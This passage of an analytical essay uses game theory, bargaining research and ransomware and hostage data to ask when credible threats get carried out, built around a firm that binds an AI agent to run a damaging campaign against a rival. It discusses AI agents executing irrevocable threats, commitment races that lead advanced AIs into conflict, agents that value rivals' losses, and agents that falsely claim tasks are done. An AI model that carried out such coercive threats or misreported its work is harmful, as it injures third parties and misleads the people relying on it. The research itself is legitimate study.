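In Payne's games, behavior depended on both the model and the prompt. Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the same open-ended scenarios, and GPT-5.2's own behavior changed greatly when the scenario had a deadline. But no prompt in those games ordered a model to carry out a particular threat, and the trading agents could harm others only by refusing to deal.

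An order to run a specific campaign on 1 July if the rival refuses is much more precise than an order to be ruthless, and models may well follow it more closely. In Project Deal, for example, one employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout its haggling over a bicycle. A model might be more reluctant to follow an order to damage a competitor, since it can decline to do something it judges harmful.

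The Danish case would make a simple experiment. An agent would receive the payoffs from the first example and a budget for advertisements. A short script that always refuses would play the rival. Some agents would have orders to run the campaign after a refusal, some would have orders only to get the rival out of Denmark, and some would receive a message on 30 June cancelling the campaign. The share of agents in each group that bought the advertisements would be a direct estimate of q, and repeating the experiment with several models would show how much q depends on the model.

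## Why believed threats are still carried out

Employers who fully expect a strike sometimes let it happen, and governments go to war after warnings they took seriously. These cases conflict with the Denmark example, which implies that nobody should ever have to carry out a threat that the target fully believes. Suppose the firm ran the experiment described above, its agent bought the advertisements in every trial, and the rival believed the results. The rival would then put q at 1. Leaving Denmark costs it 4 and refusing costs it 10, so it would leave, and the firm would never pay for a campaign.

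Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the central puzzle about war is that it is inefficient in hindsight. In his example, two states are dividing $100 and fighting would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning everything, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Similarly, both Danish firms would prefer the rival's departure (+4 and −4) to the campaign (−2 and −10). Fearon objects that many standard explanations of war show why a state might want to fight, but not why the two sides failed to make a deal both would have preferred.

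Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies the puzzle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Clifton gives three reasons why agents that maximise their expected payoff might end up in conflicts they all regret. They may hide information from each other, be unable to promise peace credibly, or fail to coordinate, for example by making binding demands that cannot all be met. Clifton thinks this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. Less perfect agents can also end up in conflict by mistake.

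### What the target can bear

The firm can count the rival's Danish shops, but it doesn't know how much closing them would harm the rival. One rival might easily absorb the loss, while another might have a bank that would call in its loans, making it worse to leave Denmark than to face any advertising campaign. If the firm threatens both, the second will refuse even though it believes the threat.

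In Fearon's model, one state chooses how much territory to seize, and the other accepts this or fights. If the first state knows exactly how much the other will tolerate, it takes that much and there is no war. If it is unsure how much harm fighting would do to the other, it has to weigh the gain from taking more territory against a higher risk of war. Fearon shows that, under very broad conditions, the first state does best by taking enough to run some risk of war. Similarly, a firm that expects most rivals to leave may find it worthwhile to threaten them all and pay for a campaign against the few that stay.

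The firm can't learn a rival's true position just by asking, because every rival would say that leaving Denmark would ruin it. Fearon discusses the same problem in 1914, when German leaders could have asked their Russian and British counterparts what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. A state faces no penalty for misstating its position, so whatever that position is, it does best to give the answer that leads to the smallest demand, and the answer reveals nothing.

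A rival could back up its answer by signing an expensive ten-year lease on its Copenhagen shop. Fearon warns that costly signals don't remove the danger and may even increase it, because a resolute state has to do something a less resolute one would not dare to do, which often means running a real risk of war. The lease shows that the rival intends to stay, but it also makes leaving more expensive. If the firm has already bound its agent, the advertisements will run anyway.

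Hard evidence works better if the rival can produce it. Suppose that rivals can open their accounts to the firm before it decides whom to threaten. Those that could never afford to leave will open them, because the firm then has no reason to threaten them. The firm will infer that the remaining rivals can better afford to leave, so those least able to afford it will open their accounts too, and so on until only rivals that would readily leave keep theirs closed. Economists call this *unravelling*. When it works, the firm threatens only rivals that will give in, and it never runs a campaign.

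Unravelling can fail if the evidence reveals too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country whose army may be strong or weak, and that has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Inspectors checking the army would also learn where the vulnerable point is, and the other country could then attack it. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the other country thinks it is probably weak, the two countries go to war, even though each could have shown the other everything. The Danish rival has a similar problem if the accounts that prove it cannot leave also list its best customers.

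DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side uses a device that reveals its secrets only if the other side's device is committed to do the same and to play its part in an agreed outcome. They prove that efficient outcomes are then always among the possible equilibria. Clifton also suggests that AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need for a deal. In the Danish case, an auditor might be enough for now, if the firm trusted one to certify that the rival cannot leave without passing on its customer list.

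### When conceding does not end the matter

The rival may also refuse because, as Schelling noted, a threatener's implied promise to stop is hard to believe. If the rival leaves Denmark at a cost of 4 and then receives the same demand about Sweden and Norway, giving in all three times will have cost it 12, more than the 10 it would lose from the campaign. Both firms would prefer a single concession with a guarantee of no further demands.

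Commitment devices should solve this kind of problem. A firm that can bind its agent to run the advertisements can probably also bind it never to make a second demand. The firm would even have a selfish reason to do so, since the guarantee makes the rival more likely to leave.

Fearon explains preventive wars in a similar way. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot promise to leave it alone later. Clifton adds the case of a holy site that two countries cannot divide. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless it had bound itself beforehand.

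### Two demands for 60 percent

Better commitment devices do not help if both sides use them at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, illustrates this with two AIs that want the same resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore be committed to demanding 60% before either finds out about the other's commitment. By then, each fully believes the other's commitment but can no longer change its own.

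This can happen even when neither agent is foolish. Suppose an agent is sure to get 40% if it asks for that much. If it locks in a demand for 60% instead, it gets 60% when the other side gives way and nothing when the other side has also locked in. Locking in is the better choice if the agent thinks the chance of a clash is below one third. If two agents each think the chance is one quarter, both will lock in and get nothing.

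In the Danish case, the rival's board might read about bound agents and irrevocably order its own agent to keep the shops open whatever anyone threatens. If the firm binds its agent on the same afternoon, it is too late for either order to influence the other side. The shops stay open past the deadline, so the advertisements run.

Commitments that sometimes fail can make such clashes harder to avoid. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes a 2008 result by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, who found that both sides may inevitably attempt aggressive commitments if they can do so only before the talks and the attempts might fail. Each side hopes that its own commitment will hold and the other's will fail. If both try, and each attempt independently holds with probability 0.8, the two commitments collide 64% of the time.

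Adding parties makes the problem worse if all of them have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that under a unanimity rule an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and that efficient ones exist only if there are few players and their commitments are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A plausible reason is that a majority can leave out anyone who has committed to demanding too much, an option the Danish firm and its rival don't have with each other.

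### The commitment race

A negotiator gains by committing first if the other side will yield to a commitment it has already seen. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what happens when everyone tries to do this. Agents that choose purely by expected consequences, and don't care how a situation came about, will threaten anyone who is likely to yield. They will also yield to any threat that is credible enough. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

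An agent that correctly predicts another's commitment and adjusts to it has in effect moved second, even if the other has not acted yet. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought much about each other, and so before they have thought carefully about what to commit to.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above a certain mathematical standard of fairness as bullying, while the other uses a slightly different standard. Years later they meet, each makes a demand that it considers fair, and they end up in all-out war, though neither set out to threaten anybody. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more thought, but does not say that this is the likely outcome.

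*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could escape the other side's influence by not simulating that side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew most of the claim, but still hoped the proposed solution would keep a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

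### Why not look first?

DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining shows why clever agents may still fail to reach a deal. Two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to limits on how it will bargain, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, and open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments. These choices eventually fix a *program* for each agent, a complete procedure for making demands and deciding what to do if talks fail. Bargaining starts once each knows the other's program. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, say 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob, each agent does whatever its program prescribes for failure, which may mean fighting.

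The model leaves out private information and assumes every commitment is fully credible, so two of Clifton's three causes are absent, but the agents can still clash. Bob could avoid this by reading Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice can anticipate that. An agent that looks first will probably adapt to what it finds, so Alice gains by adding a clause that demands more if Bob looked. Bob may then prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of a fight.

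In a follow-up essay, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni also considers a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two demands turn out to be incompatible. Alice can respond in the same way, by demanding more from any program with such a clause. Finally, Alice and Bob might reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. But two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the situation or what evidence they notice.

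Alice may even gain by refusing to listen. If Bob commits to a high demand only because he expects her to hear of it and adapt, she can deter him by cutting off communication. Similarly, the firm would have little reason to threaten a Danish rival known never to read threats. But if the firm does not know this, it may bind its agent to run advertisements against a rival that never opened the message.

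DiGiovanni claims only that the usual arguments fail to rule out such clashes, not that they are inevitable. Game theorists often assume that bargainers reach a Nash equilibrium, which requires each side to predict the other correctly. But Alice and Bob have reasons to avoid finding out what the other will do until they have committed. They could learn something from each other's past behavior, but that behavior may come from dealings with much lower stakes.

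*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) found that people handled irrevocable commitments surprisingly well. Pairs of players divided 12 euros in an ultimatum game in which the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing if they failed to agree. In some versions the responder, or both players, could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share. Theory predicted that responders would commit to 10 euros, but they mostly committed to about half of the money. When both players could commit, both chose minimum shares near half. In the late rounds, players lost almost no money to disagreement in either version with commitments, while responders in the ordinary game still rejected many offers.

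The Danish case differs from the experiment, where the 12 euros had an obvious fair division and the players had many rounds to learn that others would settle for it. The Danish demand has no obvious halfway point, and the firms face it only once. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that letting bargainers bind themselves will lead to many clashes.

### Stubborn bargainers and their imitators

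Conflict can also arise because a few bargainers are inflexible and others pretend to be. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies two players dividing a pie. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type that always demands the same share and never accepts less. Ordinary players imitate the stubborn ones, since revealing that you are flexible amounts to giving in. If the two demands add up to more than the pie, each player holds out and waits for the other to concede.

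Suppose player i demands the share aᵢ and player j demands aⱼ. In equilibrium, player i concedes at the rate

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ) / (aᵢ + aⱼ − 1),

where rⱼ measures how impatient player j is. At this rate, player j is indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. If both demand 60% and delay costs each of them 10% of the pie's value per month, each concedes at a rate of 0.2 per month. With a 5% chance that either is stubborn, all the ordinary players have conceded after about 15 months, and anyone still holding out is stubborn. As Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, his lecture notes on the model, points out, the two never agree only if both are stubborn. That happens once in 400 cases here.

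The delay is expensive all the same. An ordinary player in this example can expect to end up with the equivalent of 40% of the pie, which it could have had by giving in on the first day. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare, because the weaker player then concedes at once. A player is weaker if it is more impatient or demands more. (My numbers make the two players exactly equal, so neither is weaker and the delay would remain. Either of them could gain an advantage by asking for slightly less than 60%.)

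Laboratory evidence supports the central idea. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) introduced stubborn types into an experiment and found that other participants imitated them, although some participants were accommodating from the start.

The reassuring result about rare types may not hold if delegation becomes widespread. An AI agent with irrevocable orders behaves exactly like a stubborn type, and firms could produce such agents in large numbers. If half the agents on each side were bound to incompatible demands, the chance that two of them met would be one in four instead of one in 400. The model applies to threats that a firm carries out month after month until its rival leaves, so those meetings would lead to campaigns that never end.

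Some agents might be stubborn because of their preferences rather than their orders. Clifton mentions agents that would rather punish forever than accept less than their preferred settlement, and agents that value harm to others for its own sake. Developers could produce the second kind by accident if they trained agents to do better than their opponents instead of to do well. If the firm's agent counted every unit that the rival lost as a gain of 0.2, the rival's loss of 10 would fully offset the campaign's cost of 2. If the agent valued the rival's losses any more than that, it would want to run the advertisements, and its message would be a warning rather than a threat.

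### Mistakes about compliance

An agent may carry out its threatened campaign even against a rival that has given in, because it can misjudge whether the rival has left the market. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that AI agents make to users, defines a commitment by who owes what to whom, the condition that triggers it, the period in which it applies and what releases the debtor. A threat has the same parts, and the agent can misjudge several of them. The rival might close its last shop on 30 June but still appear in the Danish business register on 3 July, when the agent checks. Or the rival may think it has left, while the agent counts its deliveries from Malmö as continued business in the market.

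The agent also cannot safely trust a rival's claim to have left. Reid and colleagues list false claims to have finished a job as one way agents may bargain deceptively, and *Empty Commitments* counts how often agents claim to have done things they have not. A firm that knows this will tell its agent to demand strong proof, and the agent will then punish more rivals that really have left. If the agent accepts weak proof, rivals can stay and claim to have left, which lowers q.

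Suppose a bound agent misreads one departure in 20. A rival that concedes then loses 4.5 on average, still much less than if it refused, so rivals leave, and one in 20 of those faces the advertisements anyway. Higher credibility doesn't reduce these errors, and it may make them harder to correct, because explaining the mistake won't stop an agent that nobody can call off.

Reputation gives the firm a reason to be careful, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in a review of commitment devices that reputation needs accurate monitoring. Other companies that see the advertisements may not know whether the target defied the firm or obeyed and was punished by mistake.

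### What better tools would fix

Future AI systems may be much better than people at proving what they know and at making commitments that depend on what others do. That would remove some of these causes.

| Cause of an executed threat | Would better disclosure help? | Would conditional commitments help? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm does not know what leaving would cost the rival | Yes, if the rival can prove it safely | Yes, by making it safe to disclose |
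| The rival expects further demands | Little | Yes |
| Both sides bind themselves before seeing the other's commitment | Only if the information arrives in time | Partly |
| Both sides are truly stubborn | It exposes imitators but does not change the stubborn | No |
| The agent misjudges compliance | Yes, if both sides share reliable records | Only if they include a way to appeal |

Incompatible commitments are the hardest cause to remove, because agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to. Clifton suggests that agents whose commitments clash try a second bargaining procedure, and a third if that fails. DiGiovanni's objection to programs that lower their demands applies to some versions of this, because if one agent has a soft fallback, the other has a reason to open with a higher demand. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore look for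 *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side better off whatever their original strategies were.

Clifton points out that AI systems could become able to start destructive conflicts before they learn to prove their intentions, and that a system in a hurry may not make itself more transparent first. Even for very advanced systems, some facts could be impractical to disclose, such as how willing a large civilisation is to fight, if the only way to find out is to simulate it in detail. Commercial agents have simpler secrets, such as the cost of breaking a lease, so disclosure should work sooner for them.

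### Does more credibility mean more executions?

Clifton worries that greater credibility will embolden people to make more threats, so that total losses rise, whereas optimists can argue that a highly credible threat rarely needs carrying out because almost everyone gives in. Clifton also warns, citing internal modelling at the Center, that a partial improvement in credibility could make conflict worse even if perfect credibility would end it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency may make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

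We can test both views by letting the targets in the running example differ. Suppose leaving Denmark would cost 4 for 40% of rivals and 8 for another 40%. The remaining 20% will never leave, either because they cannot afford to or because they refuse all threats on principle. The firm cannot tell which kind of rival it faces. It gains 4 whenever a rival leaves and loses 2 whenever it runs the campaign, which still costs the rival 10.

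| q | Rivals that concede | Threats executed | Firm's average gain per threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | None | None, because threats do not pay | Negative |
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 45% | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 18% | 2.84 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 2.8 |

When q is between 0.4 and 0.8, only the rivals that would lose 4 give in. The other 60% refuse, so the share of threats the firm executes is 0.6q. When q is above 0.8, the rivals that would lose 8 also give in, and the share falls to 0.2q.

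Clifton's warning about partial improvements holds here. When q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, no one else gives in and the firm carries out more of its threats. Raising q from 0.5 to 1 does reduce the share of threats carried out, from 30% to 20%, as the optimists argue.

But that step also raises the firm's average gain from 1.0 to 2.8, so more firms will want to make threats. If the number of threats grows by more than half, total executions rise even though a smaller share of threats is carried out. Whether it grows that much depends on what else holds firms back, such as legal risk or conscience. Suppose these deterrents offset between 0 and 4 of the gain, spread evenly across 100 firms. At a q of 0.5, 25 firms make the threat and 7.5 campaigns run on average. At a q of 1, 70 firms make it and 14 campaigns run. If the deterrents offset less than 1 for every firm, all 100 make the threat in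 both cases, and the number of campaigns falls from 30 to 20.

The result depends even more on the starting value of q. The optimists' comparison starts at a q of 0.5, where threats are already worth making. Human managers in the Danish case would have a q near 0, so they would make no threats and run no campaigns. If they then used agents with a q of 1, there would be 14 campaigns per 100 firms instead of none. When nobody would believe a threat from a human, greater credibility can only increase the number of threats carried out. The optimists' argument is stronger where people already make threats that their targets half believe, as in many strikes and international crises.

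Firms can also use their credibility to ask for more, as the states in Fearon's model take more when they can get away with it. At a q of 0.5, the firm does better by demanding only half of the rival's Danish business. If that halves both the cost to the rival and the gain to the firm, 80% of rivals give in and the firm earns 1.4 per threat instead of 1.0, while executing only 10% of its threats. At a q of 1, it does best by demanding all of the business, and it executes 20% of its threats. So when the firm can adjust its demands, raising q from 0.5 to 1 doubles the rate of execution even if the number of threats stays the same.

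Counting campaigns also leaves out what the rivals lose by giving in. With the original demand, the two sides together lose an average of 3.6 per threat at a q of 0.5 and 4.0 at a q of 1. The loss is larger at a q of 1, even though fewer threats are carried out, because rivals that value their Danish business at 8 then hand it to a firm that gains only 4 from it.

All these percentages are invented, and the result depends on them. If only 5% of rivals never gave in, the firm would carry out 5% of its original threats when q is 1. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds many of the arguments for this overconfident. The example supports a similar view of commercial threats, in that credibility reduces executions mainly where threats are already common, demands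 are fixed and few targets are unable or unwilling to yield.

Better information reduces executions more dependably. If the firm could tell the three kinds of rival apart, it would threaten only those that would give in, and no campaign would run at any q. Rivals that will never leave would gladly identify themselves, but those that would leave have an incentive to imitate them, so the firm will need stronger evidence than a rival's own claim.

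## Extortion and the policy of refusing it

Some of the Danish rivals never leave because they refuse all threats on principle. This principle needs limits because a company that never gave way under pressure could not deal with a trade union or a supplier whose costs had risen. People who defend refusal usually mean refusing *extortion*, which is using a threat to gain a concession that leaves the target worse off than if the threatener had never approached it.

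*Extortion and trade negotiations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, breaks this idea into conditions on how the two sides rank four outcomes: the default in which nobody makes a threat, surrender by the target, execution of the threat, and retreat by the threatener. The threatener must like surrender best and like execution less than retreat or the default. The target must prefer the default to both surrender and execution. The Danish threat meets all these conditions.

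The condition on execution separates extortion from ordinary bargaining. If a carpenter walks away because a customer won't pay €900 for a table, the customer still has no table, so she is no worse off than before. The conditions do not include fairness. According to the essay, many boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, depending on the default, even though the protesters were demanding fair treatment.

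### Ransoms, strikes, lawsuits and sanctions

A ransom demand is the clearest case of extortion. When a gang encrypts a company's files and demands money for the key, the company will lose either its files or its money, though it had both before the break-in. The gang's offer is not a trade if the default is the situation before its first move. The gang might call it one because a company with encrypted files would gladly buy the key, but that argument takes the default to be the moment when the demand arrives.

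A strike is harder to classify. If the default is another year on the old wages, the employer loses from either a pay rise or a stoppage, and the strikers lose wages too, so a strike threat can meet every condition for extortion. But if the old contract has expired, the workers owe the employer nothing, and the default is no work until there is a new contract. A strike is then hard bargaining, while a surprise strike mid-contract is closer to extortion. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, also point out that the two sides can settle on any day of a strike, which makes the stoppage part of the negotiation in a way that a war usually is not.

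Whether a threat to sue is extortion depends on the claim. Suppose a trial would cost each side €50,000. A plaintiff with a sound claim for €200,000 would sue anyway, so her threat is a warning. A plaintiff with no valid claim would lose €50,000 by going to trial, so he is extorting the defendant if he demands €30,000 to drop the case. A plaintiff with a sound claim for only €20,000 would also lose money at trial. If he threatens to sue and the defendant pays him the €20,000, the defendant is worse off than if the plaintiff had never approached it, but no worse off than if it had paid its debt on time.

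Trade sanctions can also be hard to classify as extortion. Suppose a government threatens to impose a tariff, which would hurt its own consumers too, unless a neighbouring country drops a subsidy. The threat looks like extortion if a treaty guarantees the neighbour access to the market, but the tariff is closer to *retaliation* if the subsidy broke that treaty. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines retaliation as harming both sides in response to another's harmful or uncooperative act. It suggests that people accept retaliation more readily than extortion because the possibility of retaliation keeps others cooperative, whereas most people would be better off if extortion were impossible.

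*Competing Theories of Blackmail*, by Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, describes blackmail as a crime even when the threatened act is legal. For example, a photographer may be free to publish a picture of an adulterous couple, but still commit a crime by threatening to publish it unless they pay him.

### When each side accuses the other

Two honest negotiators can apply the same definition and each conclude that the other is extorting, because they assume different defaults. In 1962 the Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets assumed that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans did in Turkey.

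Two AI agents negotiating a supply contract could each regard the other's threat as extortion. Suppose the previous contract, which required payment within 30 days, has expired. The buyer's agent asks for 90 days and says the buyer will otherwise leave its shelves empty. The supplier's agent answers that the supplier will stop deliveries before Christmas unless payment stays at 30 days. The buyer's agent treats steady deliveries as normal, while the supplier's agent treats prompt payment as normal, so each truthfully tells its principal that the other attempted extortion. If both have orders never to yield to extortion, they will probably fail to reach a deal.

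Negotiators also try to change what counts as the default. A general who says that he himself is content but may not be able to restrain his army is presenting a threat as a fact about the world. An agent could do the same by saying that its client's software cancels late contracts automatically.

A target can avoid part of this argument by asking whether it would be better off if everyone knew it never yielded to this kind of demand. A rival known never to leave Denmark when threatened would be better off, because threatening it would waste money. A shop known never to pay what its suppliers ask would be worse off, because it would have no stock. Some cases remain unclear. For example, an employer known never to raise pay during a strike might have fewer strikes but more resignations.

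### Ellsberg's bank teller

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied the target's decision in lectures in Boston in 1959. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells Ellsberg's opening case. A woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with banknotes, and he gave her $3,420.

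Casselman assigns the teller a loss of 20 if he complies, 100 if he resists and she throws the acid, and 0 if he resists and she doesn't. The teller should comply if he thinks the chance of her throwing it is above 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the *critical risk*. The Danish rival's threshold of 0.4 is calculated the same way, as 4 divided by 10.

An extortionist can lower the threshold by asking for less, and ransomware gangs seem to have learned this. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, reports in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) that gangs that attack many mid-sized companies at low cost generally demand less and get paid more often than average.

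The threatener also has to seem likely enough to act. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and seeming or being irrational. A bound AI agent is an example of the first. It may also create uncertainty, which is one explanation of why British MPs backed down from a computer they did not think more likely to launch.

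### Extortion in repeated games

The programs that students faced in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma were extortionate in a technical sense, which comes from Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. With the usual payoffs, each player earns 1 per round if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. Press and Dyson found strategies that let a player X force the long-run average scores to satisfy

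X's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1),

where χ, the *extortion factor*, is greater than 1. If χ is 3, a partner who always cooperates earns about 1.91 and X earns about 3.73. X need not announce any threat. By the definition used here, this is extortion only if the default is mutual cooperation, which would have given the partner 3, and not if it is mutual defection.

Their analysis also shows when refusal can work. A partner who stops cooperating hurts both players in the hope that X will notice and lower χ. If X has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing only leaves the partner worse off. The Danish firm's bound agent is in X's position on 1 July, so a policy of refusal can help the rival only if it influences the firm before the firm binds the agent.

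### Refusal as a commitment

The rival's board could order its own agent to keep the Danish shops open whatever anyone threatens, or it could promise publicly never to give in, so that leaving would damage its reputation. Against a bound agent, with q at 1, the rival does 6 worse by refusing than by leaving, so it would have to stake more than 6 to make refusal the better choice. The firm only had to stake more than 2 to make execution the better choice. Refusal is harder to commit to because the campaign harms the rival far more than it harms the firm.

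If a share r of rivals refuse, the firm earns 4 − 6r on average, so bound threats are profitable only while fewer than two thirds refuse, as in the comparison with bluffing. The table shows what happens to 100 rivals when firms make every threat they expect to profit from.

| Rivals that refuse | Can firms recognise them? | Loss to each refuser | Loss to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | 0 | 4 |
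| 30 | No | 10 | 4 |
| 70 | Yes | 0 | 4 |
| 70 | No | 0 | 0 |

A rival that firms can recognise as a refuser is safe no matter how few others refuse. If firms can't tell the rivals apart, refusing stops the threats only when enough rivals do it. 30 refusers would suffer the campaigns without protecting anyone, but 70 would be enough to stop the threats, which would also protect the 30 rivals that would have given in. The 31st rival to adopt the policy would raise its own loss from 4 to 10 without preventing any threats, whereas the 67th would end them all. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares measures against extortion to a public good, which everyone would like someone else to provide. In practice the threats would stop less abruptly, because some threateners face higher costs than others and would give up sooner.

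Refusers are hard to recognize because rivals that would yield to a threat have good reason to claim that they wouldn't. Suppose all 30 refusers display a notice saying that they never yield. If more than 15 other rivals copy it, refusers make up less than two thirds of those displaying the notice, and threatening rivals that display it becomes worthwhile again.

Counterthreats reduce the share of rivals who must refuse before threats stop being profitable. If each refuser's agent would answer the campaign by carrying out a counterthreat that costs the firm another 3 and the rival another 1, that share falls to four ninths. But any campaign that still runs then costs the two sides 16 in total instead of 12, and outsiders may struggle to tell a rival preparing a counterthreat from one preparing a threat.

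### The argument for never yielding

A rival that has already received a threat with q at 1 does better by leaving Denmark. Under *causal decision theory*, which recommends the act with the best effects from now on, the rival should therefore leave. The argument for refusing is that the rival was threatened because it decides this way. If the firm can predict a rival's answer and threatens only those that will yield, it never threatens a rival disposed to refuse.

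Several other decision theories take into account the link between the rival's policy and the firm's behaviour. *Evidential decision theory* considers what a choice indicates about the world as well as what it causes, and *updateless decision theory* recommends the policy that would have looked best before the threat arrived. Both can recommend refusal if that link is strong enough.

In the Danish case, suppose the firm predicts each rival's answer correctly with probability p. The firm threatens a rival that would refuse only when its prediction is wrong, so that rival loses 10(1 − p) on average, while one that would yield loses 4p. Refusing is better only if p is above about 0.71.

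The same reasoning can apply to threateners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an agent that does not yet know whether it will make or receive threats. If it is equally likely to be the firm or the rival, its expected payoff is 0 from a threat that succeeds and −6 from one that fails. If its choice is correlated with those of enough similar agents, it has reason never to use extortion.

The argument applies only to threats made because the target might yield. Refusing does not deter a plaintiff who would sue anyway.

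Refusing extortion also relies on the target's policy coming first. The firm could just as easily bind its agent before looking at the rival, and expect the rival to adapt. The same difficulty drives commitment races, and the essay finds no obvious solution to it even for agents that can simulate each other perfectly.

Many threateners can't read the target's policy, which can even be an advantage to them. If a rival can inspect a firm's agent but the firm can't inspect the rival, only the firm can make a commitment that the other side sees, and the rival has to adapt to it.

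A threatener may also want to carry out a threat to frighten later targets. If running one campaign frightened them enough to be worth 3 to the firm, its payoff from execution would be +1 instead of −2. The firm would then profit from threatening known refusers too, and might pick a famous one. According to the essay, a bad reputation probably hurts most threateners more than it helps them, but this is uncertain. Targets that cannot rely on refusal can instead use surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something the target does not care about.

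If a target expects that yielding would bring enough further demands, like the ones about Sweden and Norway, it doesn't need an unusual decision theory to justify refusing.

### Hostages

The American government has refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), the policy grew out of President Nixon's answer to a question about hostages in Sudan. He said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news on the radio and, hours later, murdered two Americans and a Belgian official.

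A RAND study in the 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later political kidnappings. Kidnappers benefited even when nobody met their demands, because they gained publicity and threw governments into crisis.

Later studies disagree. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared groups of countries that made concessions more or less often, and estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, by the think tank New America, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are taken. It counts 225 American hostages since 2001, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. These totals don't account for how many people from each country were living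 or travelling in dangerous places, so they are weak evidence either way.

Both findings could be true if kidnappers often seize foreigners before learning their nationality. Ransoms paid by some governments would then encourage kidnapping in general and put Americans at greater risk too. Hostages suffer when their governments refuse to pay. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three Britons and one in four Americans. This resembles the row of the table in which 30 unrecognised refusers suffer the harm.

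### Ransomware

Ransomware provides far more cases, and the share of victims who pay has fallen sharply. Chainalysis put it at 78.9% in 2022, 62.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. The size of the last drop is doubtful, because Chainalysis also found that attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the number of payments stayed roughly flat, which would lower the rate only to about 42%. But Coveware sees the same trend among its clients, 19% of whom paid in the second quarter of 2026, as a specialist at the company said in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026).

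If ransomware gangs had faced the Danish payoffs, they would have stopped making threats long before four fifths of targets refused to pay. Instead, they listed a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

The size of the payments explains much of this. In the second quarter the average payment was about $1.88 million, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). If 19% of victims pay, an attack brings in about $357,000 on average. A few very large payments, notably by law firms, inflate this figure, but even the median payment of $150,000 would give $28,500 per attack. A gang can also publish stolen files almost for free. If carrying out a threat cost the Danish firm 0.1 instead of 2, its threats would be profitable until nearly 98%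 of rivals refused.

A policy of refusing to pay also doesn't seem to keep gangs away. The security company Check Point says gangs choose most victims based on accessibility and opportunity, according to figures reported by Help Net Security. A gang that attacks whichever network it can enter may learn only afterwards that the owner never pays.

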